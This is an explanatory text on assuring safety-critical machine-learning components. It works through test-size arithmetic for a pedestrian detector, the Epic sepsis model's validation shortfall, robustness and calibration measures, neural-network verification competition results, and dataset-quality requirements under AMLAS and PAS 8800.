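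Frame counts and encounter counts can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Suppose engineers test detectors A and B on the same 100 encounters, each with 30 frames before the last moment at which braking helps, and apply the three-frame rule:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of misses | Every tenth frame of every encounter | All 30 frames of two encounters |
| Missed frames | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
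| Missed encounters | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

B misses a fifth as many frames as A. But A always detects the person in nine consecutive frames between misses, so the car brakes every time, whereas with B it hits two people.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) bases a safety argument on hazardous patterns of misperception, which are sequences of frame errors that would cause a crash in a particular driving situation. An error about a distant car may be harmless, but a run of errors about an oncoming car during a left turn may cause a crash. For each pattern, the argument sets upper limits on how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs, and how often a crash follows. It also has to show that the patterns cover every hazardous misperception in the situation, which is probably the hardest part.

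*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies its template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracker, the program that remembers earlier detections, drops an object after 9 consecutive misses. The physics of the scenario mean that 5 more misses lead to a crash. The system can therefore tolerate 13 misses in a row but not 14, and the share of missed frames does not capture this limit.

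False alarms also add up over time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which persistent false detections caused unnecessary braking. The braking needed in each frame was moderate, between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost about 26 km/h in total.

### How many encounters a claim needs

If the detector misses no one in a test, how long must the test be before the carmaker can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000?

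Let p be the limit and imagine a detector whose true miss rate is exactly p. It gets through one encounter without a miss with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the result of another, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean run is convincing when a detector that bad would rarely produce one. Taking 5% as rare, which is what people mean by 95% confidence, gives the condition

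(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1/1,000 the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 encounters. A detector worse than the limit would be even less likely to pass. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, engineers can estimate n as 3/p.

The 95% means that a detector at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A detector that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

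A good detector can also fail this test. One that misses only 1 encounter in 2,000, half the limit, has just a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. A team can allow for one miss by planning a longer test of about 4,740 encounters. In the earlier replay of 2,000 encounters, the one miss gave an observed rate of half the limit, but at 95% confidence that result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 2.4 in 1,000.

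The same arithmetic applies to each subgroup. If the detector had found all 200 wheelchair users, the carmaker could have claimed only that its miss rate for them was below about 1.5%, which is 15 times the limit. Showing that the detector meets the limit for them would take 2,995 encounters with wheelchair users alone.

### Encounters that are not independent, and tests used twice

Recorded encounters are rarely independent. A test car may film ten pedestrians on one trip, in the same street and light, and a detector that misses one of them because of low sun will probably miss others. In the extreme case, the detector either finds everyone on a trip or misses everyone. A test of 3,000 encounters from 300 trips then amounts to 300 trials, and even with no misses it supports only a miss rate below about 1%, ten times the limit. Real recordings fall somewhere between this and full independence.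 Teams can reduce the problem by recording fewer encounters on each of many trips, or by allowing for the grouping in their calculations. Frames are the least independent, since neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so 3,000 frames from 100 encounters amount to far fewer than 3,000 trials.

Reusing test data also weakens the claim. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector, all exactly at the limit, and keeps any that passes. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The team can compensate by dividing the 5% chance of a lucky pass allowed for each version by 20, which gives 0.25%. The test then needs 5,989 encounters, about twice as many as before.

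That correction assumes that developers never see which pedestrians a version missed. If they look up the misses and train the next version on those recordings, a clean run on the same recordings may show only that the model has learned them. The method Borg and colleagues followed in their braking project therefore keeps two sets of test data. Developers use one while they work on the model. Testers use the other for verification, and it must not influence training in any way. This separation ends once the developers see the test results, so each round of repairs needs fresh data.

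### The Epic sepsis model

This arithmetic doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, as happened with a sepsis model used in hospitals in the United States. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

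*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

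Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis patients (1,709) and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. About 12% of the alerts were right. The model could have most helped the sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It identified 183 of them, or 7% of all the sepsis patients.

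One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. The model may have conformed to Epic's definition, but that definition was inadequate for a hospital that wanted warning of cases its staff might miss. A larger sample could not have fixed this, because the test-size formula deals only with chance.

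Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the explanation on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same centre by changing which scores counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they included only scores from before any sign of treatment. This problem is called label leakage, because information about the answer, such as an order for antibiotics, reaches the model through its inputs. Leakage may not explain the whole fall. Clinicians had placed significantly fewer orders by the time treatment began, so the model also had less information.

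### How the second version compares with its test scores

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the new version's test scores with its results in use. They collected data on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting immediately after each one switched to the new version.

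This time the model performed about as well as its developer had reported, or better. Epic staff had told the researchers in an online meeting that the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, and the four systems measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

A hospital cannot work out from an AUC how many patients the model will miss or how many alerts will be false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the counted sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the alerts were right. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different result.

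The share of sepsis cases the model catches also depends on which cases are counted. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model catches there from 60% to about 42%.

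The results may still overstate the model's performance. Alerts can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

Two other evaluations avoided the problem by running the new version with its scores hidden from staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85.

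The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model per hospitalization and per prediction, much as the detector's engineers could count either encounters or frames. When only the highest score from each hospitalization was counted, the AUC was 0.86. When every prediction was judged separately, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose: the first is closer to measuring whether the model ever flags a patient who will develop sepsis, and the second is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears.

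Tuttle and colleagues also found that the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but 35% among patients under 34. Its AUC for these younger patients was 0.87, about the same as for everyone, so it ranked them well, but most of those with sepsis scored below the common threshold. The group had only 54 cases, so the 35% is a rough estimate.

Even the definition of sepsis on which Epic trained the new version may not match what clinicians need. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. At one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met it. If the survey's average holds there, the typical correct alert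 would reach clinicians about five hours after they wanted to start antibiotics.

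## Robustness: whether performance survives change

The carmaker's tests measure how well the detector performed on the recordings the engineers replayed. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when something changes, and people use the word for changes as different as a slightly brighter pixel and a move to another country.

One form of robustness has an exact definition. Let f be the model, x an input such as a camera image, and ε (epsilon) a small number. The model is locally robust at x if

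f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two images, often measured as the largest change in any single pixel value. With ε = 2/255, every value may rise or fall by up to 2 of the 255 steps on the usual scale. If the model gives a different answer for any image within ε of x, that image is a counterexample and the model is not robust at x.

The definition does not require the answer to be correct. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it at every x and for every ε, because its output never changes, but it detects no pedestrians. If ε is at least 127.5/255, only a useless detector that gives every image the same answer can satisfy the definition at every x. Every pixel value lies within 127.5 steps of mid-grey, so a plain grey picture lies within ε of every possible image, and all of them must get the same answer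 as the grey picture.

Engineers therefore have to keep ε so small that no permitted change alters what the image shows. This can be difficult at night, when a person in dark clothes may differ from the background by only a few steps in pixel value. Even a modest ε may then permit changes that erase the person, and a locally robust detector would have to give the same answer with and without the person.

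Kuwajima and colleagues required the correct answer, not just an unchanged one, which fixes part of the problem. The detector that always answers "no pedestrian" then fails on every image with a pedestrian but still passes on every empty one, so its robustness score can be as misleading as its accuracy.

### Other kinds of change

Local robustness covers only small changes to images that the team already has. Four related qualities cover larger or different changes:

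- Tolerance of natural corruption is how well a model performs when fog, snow, blur or sensor noise degrades its input. Testers usually simulate the damage and report the average accuracy.
- Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs when somebody alters the input on purpose to cause an error. Testers play the attacker, often with a method called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying within ε.
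- Performance under distribution shift is how well a model does when the inputs in use differ from those in training.
- Resilience is how well and how quickly performance returns after a fault, such as a camera that restarts during a drive.

Corruption tests usually measure average performance, while adversarial tests look for the worst case. A successful attack proves that the model is not locally robust at that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a better one might have succeeded.

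*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes two forms of distribution shift. In subpopulation shift, how often each answer is correct changes, as when a car drives near a school and a larger share of its images contains pedestrians. In mechanism shift, the inputs that go with a given answer change, as when coats and umbrellas alter what pedestrians look like in winter. Other researchers also use the term "subpopulation shift" when the mix of groups within a class changes, as when the car moves to a district with more wheelchair users.

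A component can be resilient without being robust. For example, the detector might fail to detect anyone for half a second whenever low sun hits the lens, then recover completely. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres in that time, so whether the lapse is tolerable depends on the car's speed and its other means of detecting people. ECSS's *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), a draft for European space projects, treats robustness to input variation separately from the robustness of a closed-loop system, in which the network's outputs influence its next inputs. In the car, a late detection delays braking, which changes every image that follows, and replaying recordings can't show this effect.

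### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

If detectors that coped with simulated damage also coped with real fog and unfamiliar cities, a team could treat robustness as a single quality and measure it in the easiest way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers had learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Others were natural and used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure.

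Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose that one model falls from 80% on the old test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly better on the new test, but it has lost far more. The researchers fitted a curve, β, to models that had no special robustness training. It gives the accuracy to expect on the new test from a model's accuracy on the old one. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

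ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Little robustness carried over from synthetic to natural changes. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped with natural changes, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another, trained on about 300 times the usual number of images, showed no improvement.

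Another test used video frames, which are closer to what a car's camera records. The researchers took neighbouring frames that looked alike to people and scored each model on its worst answer. Models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But among models of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. The models were steadier than expected from their ordinary accuracy but wrong more often, which is a mild version of the problem with the detector that always answers "no pedestrian".

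These were classifiers from 2020, and ImageNetV2 is a subtle shift compared with a foggy night. Taori and colleagues also caution that an average over many corruptions may hide one that predicts a particular natural change. They report one counterexample to the general pattern, a method that trains on distorted images, which gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The study is a good reason not to use one robustness score for everything, but it isn't a reason to avoid using simulated fog to test how a system performs in fog.

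A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a more encouraging result for natural shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line once the axes were rescaled. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.997 for a repeat collection of small photographs and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

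Such lines do not hold everywhere. If they did, a team could improve performance under shift simply by improving ordinary accuracy, and assessing robustness as a separate dimension would add little. Miller and colleagues also tested tumour-detection models on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

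Even where a line holds, it usually lies below equal accuracy, and a team needs labelled data from the new setting to find out how far below. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give an example from road signs. Two small networks trained on German signs scored as follows on the types of sign that the countries share:

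| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input images | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| Smaller input images | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |

The network that did better on German signs did worse on Chinese ones. This comparison can't refute a trend, because it covers only two networks, each picked to suit particular sets of signs. But both networks lost more than 11 points between German and Chinese signs, a drop that no test on German roads would have revealed.

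### Shortcuts in the training data

Researchers have recently paid much attention to spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, if most pedestrians in the training images stand on zebra crossings, a pedestrian detector may partly learn to detect zebra crossings.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simulation. Shape determines the label, and colour agrees with the label with probability p in training but only 1 − p in the shifted test. At p = 0.98, training accuracy approached 99%, but accuracy on the shifted test fell to about 14%. A predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on both. Real conditions rarely reverse a cue so completely, but in this simulation the model that was more accurate on familiar data was much less accurate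 after the shift, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues usually found.

Shortcuts also occur outside simulations. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites evidence that they are common across machine-learning benchmarks, and that models have relied on image backgrounds, textures and habits in clinical records. A model that relies on shortcuts can have high average accuracy but give unacceptably poor results for some groups, as happened with wheelchair users in the invented test.

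A carmaker entering a new country would like to know whether its detector will still work before anyone has labelled local images. Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the groups in the data come with strong spurious correlations. When the researchers ran five of the methods within single categories, where those correlations were absent, the methods no longer failed, and average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance were between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods may therefore fail to warn the carmaker when its detector has learned to rely on a spurious correlation.

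Robustness is therefore better treated as several dimensions than as one. A testable requirement has to state the change, its range and the performance the component must maintain. For example, it could require the detector to miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000 in fog with visibility between 60 and 244 metres. That fog range comes from *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), which defines measurable limits for an automated parking system.

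### Signalling doubt instead of withstanding change

Suppose that 90,000 encounters happen in clear weather and 10,000 in fog, and that the detector misses 45 people in clear weather (0.05%) and 200 in fog (2%). It then misses 245 people in 100,000 encounters, about two and a half times the limit of 1 in 1,000. A component may need less robustness if it reliably signals when its answer is doubtful and the car can respond safely.

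Now suppose the component signals doubt in 180 of the 200 foggy encounters where it misses a person, and each time the car slows down early enough to avoid a collision. That leaves 20 dangerous misses in fog and 65 in total. The car now meets the limit even though the detector is no better at finding people in fog.

The calculation depends on the share of misses that come with a signal. A signal that appears in 90% of foggy encounters would not be enough, because the remaining 1,000 encounters could contain all 200 misses. A component that always signals doubt would score perfectly in this calculation, but the car would drive very slowly everywhere. The team therefore also needs a limit on unnecessary signals in clear weather.

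Calibration is one way to judge such signals. Models usually give a score with each answer, and a model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives a set of images a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian, about 90% of them do. Testers group the answers by score and compare each group's average score with the share of answers that are right. If 1,000 images score about 90% and only 700 contain a pedestrian, the detector is overconfident by about 20 points in that group. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by the number of images in each.

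If pedestrians appear in 1% of images, a detector that gives every image a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without. Calibration can also hide uneven errors, since overconfidence about one kind of pedestrian can cancel underconfidence about another. It also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, so scores that are calibrated on clear days may be far too high in fog. A detector that misses a pedestrian often reports nothing at that spot, so there may be no low-confidence detection for the car to act on.

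Another approach, usually called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether the input is unlike the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Testers measure how well a method separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones that cause errors. A new design of bus shelter may trigger a warning even though the pedestrian detector handles it correctly. A person standing with legs together on an ordinary sunny street may not trigger one, even though pedestrian detectors miss people in that posture more often.

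Shortcuts can also mislead these methods. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes unfamiliar inputs that contain a misleading cue but lack the features that matter. If a model associates zebra crossings with pedestrians, for example, a fallen tree on a crossing might be treated as familiar. The paper proposes a method to reduce this problem and reports better results than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs better would still not flag familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

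Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use the conditions around the car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace the events that could lead to it. From these events they derive conditions that sensors can measure, including light, rain, fog, sun angle and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another, combines these conditions with evidence about the data and the model. During driving, the system feeds current measurements into the network to calculate the probability of correct behaviour and the uncertainty of that estimate.

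This method could lower confidence in fog even when the detector reports nothing. But it covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and the boundaries between safe and unsafe conditions can be wrong. The two researchers also refine those boundaries automatically from simulated drives, but their printed example contains contradictory rules. One excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain conditions, and another accepts speeds above about 57 km/h in some of the same conditions.

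### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that no counterexample exists. The user gives a verification tool a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition the output must meet, and a time limit. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

Most leading tools calculate limits on what each part of the network can output. For example, a network might copy its one input, a number between 0 and 1, into two neurons and output their difference, which is always 0. But a tool that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, would calculate that the output lies between −1 and 1. These limits are too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.3.

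The tool can then divide the input range into quarters and repeat the calculation for each. Within a quarter, the two neurons can differ by at most 0.25, so the proof succeeds. This strategy is called branch and bound. The number of pieces can grow enormously in a large network, so stronger tools track relations between neurons as well as ranges.

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows what these methods can do. The table gives some 2025 results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reported by Kaulen and colleagues. Each query is a question about one property of one network, such as whether any small change to a particular image alters the network's answer.

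| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

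The largest network, VGG16, is not the hardest to verify. It had only 18 queries, and some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the benchmark's organisers removed queries that a simple method could settle, so the shares proven are lower than they would be on randomly chosen images.

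The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors. This version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. A query succeeds if, after every permitted change, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winning tool proved 61 of 72 such queries. These queries don't cover false alarms, and a real car needs much larger images. On another benchmark with 1.2 million input values, about as many as in a 640-by-640 colour picture, the tool found counterexamples to all six queries.

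Some researchers have extended proofs beyond small changes to pixels. They connect the classifier to a network that generates altered images, and verify the two together. In one benchmark the generator slants handwritten digits, and three tools settled all 72 queries. A similar method might cover fog, but the proof would apply only to fog as the generator depicts it. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

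The proofs themselves need checking. One 2025 benchmark had 50 queries, all with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was probably a mistake. Two tools, CORA and NeuralSAT, claimed 18 and 12 proofs on it. Neither lost points for them in the main ranking, because it accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly when the organisers replayed them. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding, CORA's wrong results across the regular competition rose from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17. The winning tool had none under either rule.

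Rounding matters because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe stricter rules for checking counterexamples but concede that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. The verifiers are also software, and researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build the 2026 competition's second-placed tool in two months.

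The 2026 competition had 3,618 queries on 553 networks, but its vision transformers were no larger than the previous year's. Methods are still improving. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that, on its benchmarks, a new way of calculating limits without splitting outperformed strong tools that use splitting. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, still describe a trade-off between handling large networks and always reaching an answer, and they tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs.

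The five inputs of the aircraft networks are physical quantities that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state a requirement over a range of flight situations and prove that the networks meet it. A pedestrian detector has no such inputs, and a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one recorded image. A team that proves it for 3,000 images still has to argue that this sample represents the situations on the road.

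## Data quality: whether the data fit the intended use

Data quality is how well the training and test data fit the component's intended use. The pictures a detector learned from and the recordings that testers replay can both be unsuitable. Photographs from Californian motorways may suit a lorry that stays on those roads but be nearly useless for a car sold in Norway.

The same defect has different effects in training data and in test data. A detector trained without night images will probably miss people at night, and if the test set has no night images, such failures may go unnoticed.

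Each of these five qualities explains a different failure of the detector:

- Representativeness is how closely the mix of cases in the data matches the mix in use. If nine in ten test recordings show city centres but customers drive mainly on country roads, the detector will miss more people than the test suggested.
- Completeness means that the data include every kind of case in the operating conditions, however rare. If no training image shows a person pushing a bicycle, the detector may miss such people.
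- Label accuracy means that the labels match what is in the pictures. If annotators skipped people standing half hidden behind parked cars, the detector learned to treat them as background.
- Independence of training and test data means that nothing in the test data has already reached the model in training. If engineers put alternate frames of one video into the two sets, the detector scores well on streets it has seen and misses people in new ones.
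- Timeliness means that the data still describe the world the car drives in. If the pictures are older than the spread of electric scooters, the detector may miss people riding them.

ISO's PAS 8800 has a longer list, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Kelly and colleagues define integrity to mean that neither natural noise nor deliberate tampering has altered the data.

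Sources define data quality terms differently, as they do with robustness. Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems*, define completeness as freedom from missing values and measure it by counting them. They developed their definitions for a system that sorts purchase orders at the electronics company Fujitsu, where a missing value can be an empty field in an order. By that measure, a set of street photographs with no night images would count as complete. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, also require the data to cover the operating conditions, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances.

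Several of the other metrics that Siebert and colleagues suggest also work poorly for camera images. They suggest outlier detection for finding errors, but this can miss a lamp post labelled "pedestrian", because the picture itself is not unusual. They measure how current the data are by their age, but a ten-year-old photograph of a man in the rain is still useful. To check that training and test data are independent, they suggest statistical tests such as the t-test, which compares the averages of two samples. Near-copies shared between the two sets make them more alike, so a test for differences will not find them.

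### Training data that leak into the test

The test-size calculation requires encounters that are independent of one another. The test data must also be separate from the training data, and a carmaker can meet either condition without the other.

Some public driving datasets do not properly separate training data from test data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two well-known datasets for training and testing models that draw road maps. In both, the training, validation and test sets overlap in the places they cover. When researchers re-divided the data to remove this overlap, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best came into doubt.

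Engineers can look for leaks by giving every image a short code based on its appearance, so that similar images get similar codes, and comparing the codes across the two sets. Researchers tried this on two other driving datasets, Cirrus and KITTI. It would probably catch neighbouring video frames, but pictures of the same crossing in summer and winter may look quite different and still share features that a model can memorise, so dividing the data by place is safer.

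### How AMLAS and PAS 8800 set requirements for data

A team needs to know which data to collect before it can judge what it has. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the safety argument for a learned component. Borg and colleagues followed it in their emergency braking project. It starts from the safety requirements on the component and derives requirements for the data under four headings:

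- Relevant data match the setting in which the component will work. For example, the camera that took the pictures should sit about where it sits on the car, and pictures for a European detector should show European road furniture.
- Complete data cover the ways in which that setting varies, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on a rural road and urban street lighting.
- Accurate data have correct labels, and the requirement has to say what correct means. In one example, annotators record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway.
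- Balanced data have a suitable distribution of samples. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that performed impressively, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to check a dataset's balance across features as well as across the answers the model gives. Even if half the pictures contain a pedestrian, nearly all of those pedestrians may be adults.

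They also require a report that justifies the data requirements, and a log of the decisions made while collecting and processing the data. Teams may use simulated or altered images where real ones are too dangerous or expensive to get, such as images of a child running in front of a fast car, but they then have to show that the difference between simulation and reality does not matter for safety.

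The four headings do not include independence, but the method covers it by keeping verification data separate, as Borg and colleagues also did. Unlike the people who collect training data, those who collect verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues note that difficult conditions rarely occur together in ordinary recordings, so these collectors should seek out combinations of them.

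ISO organises the same work as a life cycle in clause 11 of PAS 8800. Applied to the pedestrian detector, its stages could go as follows:

1. Requirements. Since the car may drive at night, the team requires night images of people at every distance from which the car might have to brake.
2. Design. The team decides which images to record, simulate or make by altering others, and which details, such as weather and place, to store with each.
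3. Implementation. The team collects and labels the images.
4. Verification. The team checks the finished set against the requirements, for example by counting the night images.
5. Validation. The team checks that the set serves its purpose, for example by trying a detector trained on it in realistic night scenarios.
6. Maintenance. The team watches for changes on the road and updates the set.

A safety analysis runs alongside the first three stages to find gaps in the data that could lead to harm. For example, the team may notice that people standing between two street lamps are in near darkness and add a requirement for pictures of people in that position. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the goal of the whole cycle as finding insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety and proposing countermeasures. ISO's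 final draft devotes about six of the clause's sixteen pages to this analysis, more than to any other stage. That emphasis seems right, because verification can only check the data against requirements that someone thought to include.

### What 60,000 images can cover

Suppose the car's operating conditions include five types of weather, four light levels, six road types and five kinds of pedestrian, which make 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations. A test set of 60,000 images spread evenly across them has 100 images of each, so a check for missing combinations finds none.

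Assume that each image shows a separate, unrelated encounter, and that the detector misses nobody in any of them. By the test-size formula, 100 encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate in that combination is below about 3%, which is 30 times the limit. The same test supports stronger claims about larger groups:

| Group of images | Number of groups | Images in each | Miss rate shown to be below about |
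|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1 | 60,000 | 0.005% |
| One weather | 5 | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| One weather and light level | 20 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One weather, light level and road type | 120 | 500 | 0.6% |
| One full combination | 600 | 100 | 3% |

The carmaker can claim that the detector meets the limit of 0.1% in fog at night, but not that it does so for children on country roads in those conditions. To support the claim for every combination separately, the carmaker would need 600 × 2,995 images, or about 1.8 million. With fewer, it has to assume that a detector that finds adults in fog and children in clear weather will also find children in fog. The clean test does not show whether this is true.

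A finer description of the road makes the problem worse. If the team also distinguishes four degrees to which something hides the pedestrian, the same images are spread over 2,400 combinations with 25 images each, and finding no misses in a combination supports only a miss rate below about 11%. A team could therefore make its data look complete by describing the road coarsely. Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to justify the levels whenever they divide a continuous quantity into steps. In their own example, 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven weathers and eight degrees of occlusion make 16,856 combinations. They concede that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so the team has to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

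An evenly spread data set is also unrepresentative. If fog is one of the five weather conditions, it fills a fifth of the images, although it might account for 1% of driving. If a detector misses 1% of people in fog and 0.01% otherwise, its miss rate on the even set is about 0.21% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.01%), twice the limit. On a representative set it is about 0.02%, a fifth of the limit.

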